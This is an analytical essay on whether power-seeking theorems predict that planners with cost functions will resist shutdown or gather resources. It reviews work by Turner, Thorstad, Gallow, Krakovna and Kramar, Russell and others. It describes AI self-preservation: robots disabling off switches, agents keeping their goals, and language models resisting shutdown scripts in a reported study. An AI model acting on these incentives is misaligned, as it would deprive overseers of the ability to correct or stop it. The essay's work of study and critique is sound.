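This is a finite-horizon planner with H = 1,000, no running cost and a score for the final screen alone. Turner and Tadepalli note that an exhaustive search to that depth could compute its choice, although such a search is infeasible in practice. There is no discount rate, and nothing after step 1,000 matters. The tendency to keep options open therefore doesn't depend on an infinite future or a discount rate near one, although the 2021 theorem about shutdown used the long-run average.

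The extended result depends on an objective that can vary over the final screens and a procedure that can reach the larger group of screens. The second condition depends on the horizon, because the larger group would be empty if the agent had too few steps to leave the room. Scoring only the final screen also simplifies the problem greatly, because the route to a screen does not affect the score, whereas it does affect the total for a planner that adds up cost at every step.

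Engineers seldom assign a separate number to every possible screen, so the paper also considers a reward with four weights, one for each kind of item. The agent can finish with a key or with nothing if it stays in the room, and with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet if it leaves. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives n = 3, so for at least three quarters of the permutations a maximizer is at least as likely to leave as to stay. The fraction can be higher. If all the weights are positive and the agent has time to collect both a key and a sword, a perfect maximizer leaves under every permutation.

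The result can differ when the agent has to learn. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game, which means it never obtained the first key. It therefore gets no training signal from any reward for items, and it stays in the first room whatever the weights are. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable here. They expect high retargetability from Go-Explore, a later method that records promising places and returns to them to explore further, and from planning algorithms that can reliably find valuable combinations of items. They base these judgements on published results and reasoning about the game, not on their own experiments. They also exclude a reward of zero for everything, because permuting zeros changes nothing and a learner with no signal tends to stay where it is.

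### First actions and final outcomes

The same theorem can give opposite predictions, depending on what the objective assigns values to. Montezuma's Revenge has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose the player will die unless its first action is down. If the objective gives a different value to each first action, a maximizer picks down for only a fifth of the permutations of those values, so it usually dies.

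Now suppose the objective values final screens instead, and that going down leads to 20 possible final screens while every other action leads to a single "game over" screen. If all 21 screens have different values, the "game over" screen is best in only one of every 21 permutations of those values, and the maximizer goes down in all the others. Both calculations are correct, but only the second gives a tendency to survive, because there survival is a means to something that happens later.

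Turner and Tadepalli's example of a random agent picks a final screen at random and then carries out a policy that leads to it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

The distinction also limits what Proposition A.11 implies for real planners. The proposition assumes that the best-of-k rule draws its k options uniformly. Many real planners instead draw random action sequences, predict the result of each and keep the one with the lowest cost. These draws may not be uniform over options, because many sequences may lead to the same outcome. Suppose 98% of sequences end with the ghost and 1% with each fruit. A planner that draws ten sequences has an 82% chance of seeing only the ghost, in which case it picks the ghost whatever its objective is. Permuting the objective can't change that choice, so the theorem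 predicts nothing about this planner. If it drew a thousand sequences, it would almost always see both fruits, and the tendency would return.

### From the theorem to predictions about AI

Turner and Tadepalli describe three situations in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying. In the first, the AI shares human interests; people would want a robot mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation, for example. In the second, the AI's decision-making isn't retargetable. In the third, the AI is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes, which they consider less concerning but also less useful. The second situation includes agents too weak to reach the larger set, like DQN, and agents whose designers never consider the permuted objectives.

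The theorems about decision rules have full proofs, but support for other parts of the argument varies. The main text treats Montezuma's Revenge semi-formally and leaves the proofs for maximizers to an appendix. One learner tries five actions over 100 trials and then keeps the one that seemed best. The appendix proves that it is fourfold retargetable by treating its chance of finding the best action as close to 1. By the paper's formula, that chance is at least 92% if the learner tries a different action in a tenth of trials, but the lower bound falls to 22% if it does so in one trial in a hundred.

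The authors acknowledge that they are speculating when they claim that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. They reason that a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks, and that this flexibility is close to what retargetability means. They predict that advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world, but this also requires that trained agents pursue goals of their own within a model of the world and that different reward settings give them different goals. Neither assumption is needed for a planner with an explicit cost function. In 2022 the authors considered reinforcement learning agents safe in this respect only because those agents could not yet learn the long sequences of actions involved.

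One of their conjectures is relevant to finite horizons. If a procedure approaches a limit as it runs for longer, and the limiting procedure tends to seek power, they expect the procedure itself to do so after some finite time, under mild conditions. Their example is value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that improves its estimate of every state's value in repeated rounds. If it starts from estimates of zero and stops after t rounds, it makes the same choice as a planner with a horizon of t steps and the same discount rate. The conjecture would therefore extend the tendency to planners with a sufficiently long horizon, but it doesn't specify how long, and the required horizon could exceed any that an engineer would use.

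## The objection that a count of objectives does not describe one cost

The most direct objection to applying the power-seeking theorems to a planner with a known cost function is that the planner minimizes that function, not the thousands of others that one could make by rearranging its values. The philosopher David Thorstad first criticized the theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad observes that anyone who knows the rewards and the environment also knows which actions are optimal. A count over objectives can therefore only help someone who is unsure what the objective is.

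### What a permutation says about an agent

Thorstad uses the eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can go left, go right or switch off. One reward function assigns 3 to Off, 2 to each left-hand room, 1 to each right-hand room, and 0 to the start and the corridors. Thorstad writes it as (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), with Off listed first. Subtracting each number from 3 turns this reward into a cost. Off then has a cost of 0 and every other state has a positive cost, so a planner with this cost switches off whatever its horizon.

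Exchanging the rewards of Off and one of the right-hand rooms gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3). With these rewards, an agent patient enough to accept an unrewarded step in the corridor goes right. If Off exchanges rewards with a left-hand room instead, a patient agent goes left. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these values among the eight states. By long-run average reward, Off is strictly best in 321 of them, ties for best in 149 and is not best in 1,210. The theorem about shutdown is therefore correct about this orbit, even though the agent still switches itself off under the original rewards.

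Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". The agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them, so the 1,210 arrangements do not affect its choice.

The permutations could perhaps matter less directly, by standing for agents that the designers might easily have built instead. An agent that accepts shutdown would then be a lucky accident, and a company that trained many similar agents should expect most of them to resist. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the theorems, but argues against it with an example about people. A person can help an old lady across the road, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. The reverse values are just as easy to write down, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have had them. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 as further options, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible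 arrangements of the values. The person is no more likely to commit one, because the number of possible crimes had no influence on how they got their values.

The example assumes an agent that learned its values reasonably well, but Thorstad points out that the model of Turner and colleagues contains no learning. When engineers write a cost by hand, the nearby alternatives are the other formulas they might have written. Few of these are permutations, so permutations are a poor model even of the mistakes engineers make. If someone puts the wrong weight on speed in the docking robot's cost, the costs of many states change together, and standing still at the dock still costs zero. If they forget the off state, it usually gets a cost of zero rather than a random draw from the other states' costs.

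Thorstad credits the theorems with more than they prove. Thorstad summarizes them as showing that, at any discount rate, most reward functions rank going right at least as high as going left, and going left at least as high as shutdown. The comparison with shutdown holds only under the long-run average. Suppose two of the eight states cost 1 per step and the others are free. At any discount rate below 1, switching off is optimal in 21 of the 28 arrangements and going right in 20. The error doesn't weaken Thorstad's objection, because it overstates the theorems being objected to.

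Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong premise for concluding that AI systems will disempower humanity. It would explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect a system to try. Something can be useful for a goal without justifying every means of getting it. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank to get it. Similarly, if a planner's cost function includes a large penalty for harming people, staying on may lower one term while the means of staying on raise another, and the plan depends only on the total.

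### Dreamland

In Thorstad's other main argument, the agent stays the same but the environment changes. A network of states called Dreamland replaces the single off state. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms on either side. The theorem about single actions then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

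One orbit consists of the reward functions that assign 1 to one state and 0 to all others. With a single off state, Off gives the highest long-run average reward for one member of this orbit, and the rooms do for four. If ten dream states replace Off, Dreamland gives the highest average for ten members, and the rooms still do for four.

Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could easily remedy the danger by adding a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Defenders can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it abandons the method of counting states. If ten dream states count for no more than one off state, then the number of states in a region does not indicate what agents will do there, and the fact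 that there is only one off state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

One could answer that the modeller should merge states that no sensible objective would distinguish. Merging the dream states brings back the original environment and its majority for staying on. But the theorem does not specify which states to merge. The modeller has to judge which differences real objectives are sensitive to, and any prediction then depends mostly on that judgement.

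The example is an even stronger objection when the planner has one known cost. If every dream state has the cost that Off had before, a plan that enters Dreamland at step 3 has the same predicted total as a plan that switched off at step 3, and the totals of all other plans are unchanged. The count was four to one against shutdown and is now ten to four in favour of it, but the planner makes the same choice as before.

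### What random desires favour

J. Dmitri Gallow doubts the conclusion even for an agent whose objective nobody knows. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random. These desires assign a number to every "world", meaning a complete history that includes Sia's own choices. The numbers for different worlds are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value.

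In a single decision between any two acts, including staying on and shutting down, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, Sia is biased towards those that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over several independent draws, so it tends to fall near the middle, while the value of a guaranteed outcome is more often extreme and so more often the best or the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, which is 1 for a guaranteed outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. If values follow a normal distribution and Sia can choose between two guaranteed outcomes and one coin toss, it picks each guaranteed outcome about 35% of the time and the toss about 30%.

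Gallow notes that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping it alive may make the future harder to predict than shutting it down would. The bias towards acts that leave less to chance could then favour shutdown. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% when there are three.

Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of decisions. One is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can choose between prizes a and b later, or change its desires now so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of the three worlds are identically distributed, it therefore keeps its desires two thirds of the time. This is somewhat relevant to shutdown, because Sia may resist being switched off by people who want to change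 its desires.

The other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes in all and their values are identically distributed, Sia waits on the first day 80% of the time. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to distinguish this bias from a bias towards staying alive, which it resembles. At each turn Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin by playing, because playing can lead to more decisions and the safe option can't. Sia is therefore much more likely to play at the first turn than to take the safe option, even though a plan of playing four times gives only a 48% chance of survival.

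Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that an act's probability is greater than 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

Gallow's results don't transfer directly to planners, because the desires can vary in more ways than a cost on states can. Gallow lets desires concern the act itself, and proves that for every available act, infinitely many desires make it strictly the best. This is false for costs that depend only on the state. In the eight-state environment, no such cost makes it strictly best to alternate between the two right-hand rooms. Every plan that passes through a state also incurs the same cost there. So random state costs might have a general bias towards self-preservation even though Gallow's random desires don't.

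### The dispute over plans

A similar issue came up in the comments on a draft of the paper, which Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?*. The dispute was about how an agent handles a series of decisions. A "resolute" agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want at each later stage and works backwards, as dynamic programming does. For a resolute agent, Gallow could treat whole plans as single acts and conclude that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred.

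One commenter proposed a test case in which a world is described by 1,000 numbers and an agent has a million steps to change them. The commenter expected most random desires to favour gaining technology and resources early, to have more control later. Gallow replied that this case involves two opposing biases, since more plans may begin with such a step, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger, and claimed certainty only for the result about pairs of plans.

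The commenter accepted that result but thought it answered the wrong question. Suppose one plan makes a million small edits, while another spends the first step improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But whether agents will pursue technology depends on how many of the best plans begin by improving it, and that could be nearly all of them. The commenter was right that these are different questions. In the game with five prizes, any two plans are also equally likely to be preferred, yet four of the five begin by waiting.

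The commenter also removed both biases from the example. In the revised version, the agent knows exactly what each action will do, and technology increases the size of an edit from 0.01 to 0.1 without adding actions.

Whether technology still has an advantage depends on how values vary between similar worlds. In a simpler case, an agent moves along a line for ten steps and cares only about where it ends up. Each step moves it by 1 or, with better technology, by 10. Ignoring the step that the improvement takes, the agent can finish in eleven places either way. If every place has an independent value, the best of the eleven is no better on average with technology than without it. But if neighbouring places have similar values, the eleven places within ten units of the start have nearly the same value. The widely spaced places that technology reaches vary more in value, so the agent usually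 does better with it.

Other commenters objected to Gallow's independence condition, arguing that worlds that share features should have related values. Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead. One reader answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one training produces, and that this distribution is far from obviously dangerous.

### Turner on counting and training

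Turner has come to a similar view. In a March 2024 forum post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner lists the 2021 and 2022 papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments". Turner and Tadepalli had already acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. In the post, Turner also rejects the step from "most functions have this property" to "training will probably produce a function with this property".

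Its main target is the argument that training will produce schemers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Schemers are AI systems that behave well only to pursue other aims later. Turner quotes a parallel argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. The network sees some of the possible sums during training. For every pair of numbers it has not seen, thousands of answers are possible and only one is correct, so nearly all functions that fit the training examples are wrong almost everywhere else. By the logic of counting, the network should fail on new sums, but it learns to add.

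The count goes wrong because it treats all functions as equally likely. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others. Turner writes that a sound version of the argument would need to estimate the volume of parameter space that leads to each kind of behaviour. This is much harder than counting functions, and nobody can yet do it reliably for future systems.

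The post doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Turner still worries about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects, and the argument explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. In a footnote, Turner suggests that control theorists in the 1950s spoke "reasonably" of minimizing cost, and that reinforcement learning researchers later adopted similar language where it fits less well. The control theorists' language fits planners with an explicit cost, but the objection to counting still applies to such planners if training produced the cost.

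### A cost that training does not settle

The best reply to this objection is that designers don't always decide the whole objective. If a planner learns its cost from data, the data cover only some states and don't determine the cost of the others. The same is true of the objective, if there is one, that a reinforcement learning agent acquires in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the counting method to the part that the data don't determine.

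They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always have a coin at the far end. Rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level both fit the agent's behaviour in training. When experimenters moved the coin, an agent trained this way ignored it and ran to the end.

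Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action leads with certainty to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that rewards are never negative. They count the off state's reward once, because the episode ends there, while other states can give their reward repeatedly. For a state that the agent can keep returning to, V is the discounted number of visits it can make, with the first step after the choice given full weight. If the agent reaches such a state at the tenth step and stays there, V exceeds 1 when the discount rate is above about 0.82.

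The proof swaps the rewards of these two states. Suppose the off state has a reward of 5, the revisited state has a reward of 2, and V = 2. Shutting down is worth 5 and going to the revisited state is worth 2 × 2 = 4, so shutdown is optimal. After the swap, shutting down is worth 2 and going to the revisited state is worth 5 × 2 = 10, so the agent stays on. The same happens whenever shutdown was optimal before the swap and V is greater than 1, because the off state must have had the higher reward, and that reward is worth more at a state the agent can visit repeatedly.

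Each such state provides a different exchange. If there are n of them, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is at least as good as shutting down under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit within the training-compatible set. With nine revisitable states, the share is at least 90%. A higher discount rate can increase n by bringing more states above the threshold.

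Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative (with negative rewards, repeated visits would count against staying on).
- The discount rate is high.
- The new situation is so different that the agent can't get back from it to any state it visited in training.

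The proof seems to need one more condition. Krakovna and Kramar argue that exchanging rewards between two unvisited states can't affect whether a reward function fits the training data. But suppose the agent regularly passed an open door in training and never went through it. A reward function with an enormous reward behind the door doesn't fit that behaviour, because going through would have been better. Leaving a state unvisited is evidence about its value if the agent could have gone there. The exchange is safe if the agent couldn't reach the unvisited states during training. The sixth assumption doesn't guarantee this, because it only rules out travel in the other direction.

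### Albino snakes

Thorstad (2026) concentrates on the second assumption, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. Under this assumption, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. Suppose someone who has never seen an albino snake finds a pet one unattended. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If experience did not constrain behaviour in new situations, the chance of walking away would be at most even, and each further option would reduce it. But a person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal this snake. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

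CoinRun itself supports Thorstad on this point. The training-compatible set places hardly any limit on rewards in levels where the coin has moved, so it includes functions that reward standing still, jumping on the spot or stopping halfway. A function drawn at random from this set would seldom produce an agent that runs straight to the end of every new level. The real agent ran to the end because its training had strengthened a simple pattern that carried over to the new levels.

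But the pattern that carries over may not be the one designers wanted. The agent in CoinRun generalized systematically and still got the goal wrong. Language models have shown something similar in shutdown experiments. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

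These models have no explicit cost function, so the results are only indirect evidence about planners. Resistance to shutdown varied with the instructions and the model, as one would expect if training had taught the models to finish tasks and to follow instructions, with the strength of each tendency differing between models. The results fit neither a random draw over goals nor a dependable habit of accepting shutdown. Thorstad thinks the study gives little support to fears of catastrophe because it covered one harmless task, but he grants that training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would make systems safer.

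### Hand-written and learned costs

What we can learn from a count therefore depends on where the cost came from.

When engineers write the whole cost by hand and know the planner's model, they can compare the lowest-cost plan that leads to shutdown with the lowest-cost plan that avoids it. Whether the planner avoids shutdown depends on those two totals, and knowing that 72% of the rearranged costs would favour staying on doesn't change either of them. If the model is too large for an exact search, the engineers may be unsure which plan is best, but their uncertainty is about the consequences of a known formula. Running the planner on many simulated shutdown requests gives better evidence about those consequences than counting how many other formulas favour staying on.

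The count has some use before anyone has written the cost. It shows that an environment has many states where the planner could settle and only one where it is off, so an objective chosen without considering shutdown could easily favour staying on. This gives designers a reason to check the off state's cost. But the count doesn't estimate the probability that the finished planner will resist shutdown, because engineers don't assign costs to states at random.

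Krakovna and Kramar's argument applies more readily to a learned cost than to a hand-written one. A planner with a learned cost satisfies their first assumption by construction, because it has an explicit objective that came out of training. Many planners combine learned and hand-written costs. In the truck planner of Hamze and colleagues, the terminal cost comes from a trained network. If the training data contained no shutdowns, the designers have not decided what terminal cost the network gives to a truck that someone has switched off, even if they wrote every other term themselves.

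Some ways of filling such a gap are more likely than others. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its estimate for a truck that is switched off will probably resemble its estimate for a truck standing still in the same place. If standing trucks had a high cost in the training data because they blocked traffic, the network will assign a high cost to shutdown too. If they had a low cost because they avoided collisions, it will assign a low one. In both cases one can predict the sign of the error from the training data, which a count over permutations does not use.

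A learned cost also has a practical advantage over a goal hidden in a trained policy, because engineers can evaluate it. After training, they can feed the off state into the network and read its cost, which they then know as well as if they had written it by hand. They are still uncertain about states that nobody has thought to check. They can estimate how far to trust the network on those states by keeping some shutdown cases out of the training data and comparing its outputs for those cases with the costs they intended.

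## The argument that one fixed objective is enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Omohundro consider one machine with one task and ask what happens to the task if someone switches the machine off. They don't count objectives, so if their reasoning is sound, the objections to counting don't affect it, and it applies even to a planner whose cost function the designers know exactly.

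### Coffee and chess

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public argument from 2019 in which Russell made the remark about the dead robot and its coffee more precise. He described a Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell claimed that the agent will necessarily press the button, even with no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

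Suppose the trip takes ten steps and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each step. If the robot ignores the button, it delivers the coffee about 90% of the time. If it first spends one step pressing the button, and the human can still act during that step, it succeeds 99% of the time. Because the objective includes only the coffee, the robot would still press the button if the risk per step were one in a million. The word "necessarily" is justified only if the objective doesn't penalize delay. With a small penalty for each extra step, the robot would ignore a sufficiently small risk.

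LeCun first replied that the motive disappears once the robot has brought the coffee, and people can then turn it off. That is true of Russell's example, but the robot presses the button before it gets the coffee, so the incentive still arises even though it doesn't last. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that started the argument, asked why attacking the human should be optimal. People might retaliate, and a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect its switch in countless other ways, such as with a force field. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the model, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Russell was right about the model, but Zador had a point about its realism, since resistance in the model always works and carries no penalty.

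Fetching coffee comes to an end, but Omohundro's chess machine has a reason to stay on for as long as it could be playing. By the same reasoning, he argues that it should acquire resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, had already applied this reasoning to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers. He allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. He dismisses them too quickly in the case of cost minimizers, because a docking robot that is still far from its dock in effect has the goal of turning itself off if being off has zero cost.

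Russell's wider criticism explicitly covers planners. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Its examples include programs that search for the least-cost sequence of actions, and controllers from control theory that minimize a cost.

### What the argument assumes

For a planner, the argument needs four premises:

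1. The task takes time, and some of it is still undone when the possibility of shutdown arises.
2. Being off prevents the rest of the task, and the cost function charges for what remains undone.
3. The planner's model includes the off state and predicts which actions lead to it.
4. The planner has some way of resisting that costs less than it saves.

If all four are true, complying with shutdown is not the lowest-cost plan, whatever other cost functions would favour.

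The second half of premise 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose the coffee is three steps away, the horizon is ten steps, and each step without coffee costs 1. If nobody interferes, the robot's total cost is 2. If someone switches it off at the first step and the missing coffee still costs 1 per step, the total is 10, so staying on lowers the total by 8. But if the off state costs zero, the total is 0 and shutdown is the best plan. Russell's example avoids this problem because it uses a reward, which a robot that is off never collects. The horizon also matters, because over two steps the robot can't get the coffee in either case. If missing coffee still costs 1 per step, the total is then 2 whether the robot is on or off.

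The planner must also treat its cost function as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes a game in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable the switch. It shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational and so would never press it by mistake. The robot has a reason to preserve the switch only if it is uncertain how good the outcome would be and treats the human's decision as evidence. A planner with one given cost function has no such uncertainty unless its designers build it in.

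### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's reasoning into a mathematical model. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls their paper the exception among the power-seeking theorems because it doesn't build on the model of Turner and colleagues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model uses no permutations and no distribution over objectives.

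Their universe consists of n regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also has a set of resources to divide among the regions, which can include energy, matter or technologies that make new actions possible. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns some resources, which may be more or fewer than it used. Uncommitted resources carry over to the next step. One action, HALT, needs no resources and is always available.

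A strategy is a finite sequence of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region. Its value depends only on the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest U. The theorems use a few more definitions:

- The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's state makes no difference to U.
- A null action produces no resources beyond those the agent committed to it.
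- A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region that returns at every step at least what it uses, and at some step returns more. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy doesn't need in other regions.

Lemma 1 starts from a strategy with only null actions in some region. If there is a compatible cheap lunch in that region, the agent can add it and still do everything it did elsewhere, because at each step it has at least the resources it had before. If the agent is indifferent to the region, this doesn't change the strategy's value.

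Theorem 1 follows directly. If some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. But another optimal strategy might leave the region alone.

Theorem 2 rules that out under stronger conditions. Let u be the best value the agent can achieve in the other regions without resources from region i. Suppose that some plan for those regions has a value above u, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources the plan needs at each step. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. This is because the lunch and the plan together are worth more than u plus the constant value of region i, while a strategy with only null actions in region i is worth at most that sum.

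Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that is not quite indifferent to region i. Let Δ be the most that the region's state can change U. If the better plan is worth more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. For example, if the extra resources raise the value elsewhere from 10 to 14, the agent takes them whenever Δ is less than 4.

### The Bit Universe

In the paper's worked example, each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip one bit in each region from 0 to 1 or back. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

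Suppose region h has a weight of zero, the others have positive weights, and the others contain at least m zeros at the start. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one, because any strategy that leaves two or more unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the unburned bits in h and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bits there, because h supplied too little energy to flip all the zeros. It could have burned a bit in h instead and, if necessary, burned another to set the bit it spared elsewhere to 1.

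This proof adds steps to the end of a strategy whenever they help, so the strategies are finite but have no fixed horizon. A fixed horizon can change the result. Take two regions of four bits each: region h, with a weight of zero, and another region with a weight of 1 that starts with four 0s. The most 1s the agent can produce, not counting the final HALT as a step, are:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
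|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving h alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Using h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agent has the same objective at every horizon. With up to three steps, it does just as well by burning bits in the region it values, since it has no time to flip them all. With four steps it has to use h, and with five it burns every bit there.

If h has a positive weight, an optimal agent still leaves at most one 0 there, because if two were left, it could burn one to turn the other into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever the agent's values are, it doesn't leave h alone. They add that people living in h would probably not get what they want, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

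In the 2024 working paper, Thorstad accepts the result about indifference but finds it unsurprising, noting that people who care little for coffee beans grind them up every morning. For the other case, Thorstad points out that designers choose the weights and could give h a large one, which would lead the agent to move resources into h. This is a fair objection to forecasting disaster from the model, though a large weight helps the people in h only if the number of 1s is a good measure of what they want. The objection does not affect the theorems, which describe what an agent does with whatever utility function it has.

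### How closely the model fits a planner

Like a finite-horizon planner, this agent has one fixed objective, acts for a finite number of steps and doesn't discount. The closest match is a planner with a terminal cost and no running cost. Thorstad describes the agent as adding up utility over all the steps, but the original paper doesn't. If all strategies have the same length, though, the first two theorems also hold for a running total, because the agent's actions in region i still don't change the score of the other regions. In Theorem 3, the state of region i could then matter at every step, so the threshold Δ would grow in proportion to the horizon.

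The model also makes assumptions that many planners don't meet. The agent finds the exact optimum, which the authors admit comes close to assuming omniscience. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave any surplus unused without penalty, whereas real stockpiles need storage and may provoke other people. An action in one region can affect another only by changing the agent's resources.

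The paper also treats actions as free. A planner whose cost ignores the state of some region may still leave it alone because going there uses fuel. One example the paper gives of a "cheap lunch" is making solar panels, which uses energy first and recovers it later. Strictly, the paper's definition excludes this, since each action must immediately return whatever it uses. The difference matters when the horizon is short, because a panel that takes twenty steps to recover the energy used to make it is a net loss over ten steps.

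More importantly, the theorems are about acquiring resources, not avoiding shutdown. Self-preservation is hard to represent in the model because the agent is not part of the modelled universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a remedy they call crude, in which the agent permanently loses all effective actions if certain regions enter certain states. Even then, Theorem 2 doesn't imply that the agent will protect its off switch. Blocking the switch produces no new resources, so it is a null action unless the modeller treats continued operation as a resource. The agent would still block the switch if that led to a better final state, but only because the agent is optimal by definition, as in Russell's example. The paper concludes that powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives to "self-preserve and amass resources", but its theorems support only the claim about resources.

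### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney treats survival more directly, using a framework in which an agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries it can bring about from there. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways and asks how a "random agent" would choose between two options, A and B. A random agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of values and gives complete indifference a probability of zero.

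| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does | Tarsney's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Chooses A more often | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Chooses A at least as often | Weakly convergent |
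| Permuted interiority | A extends a relabelled copy of B's set in every direction | Chooses A more often | Strictly convergent |

Three of these results depend on a distribution over objectives, much like the counts over permuted rewards, but the interiority result holds separately for each utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally. Because A extends B's set in every direction, A offers a lottery like B's best one but with a little less probability on a worse outcome and a little more on a better one. An agent with any such utility function therefore does strictly better with A.

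Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists can only do nothing, so it has a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too. Tarsney acknowledges some idealization here. A machine that stays on and does nothing may not produce the same consequences as one that is off. An idle drone falls out of the sky, and a robot that ignores a shutdown command may alarm its operators. If the cost function assigns a low cost to the off state itself, a machine that stays on may be unable to match it.

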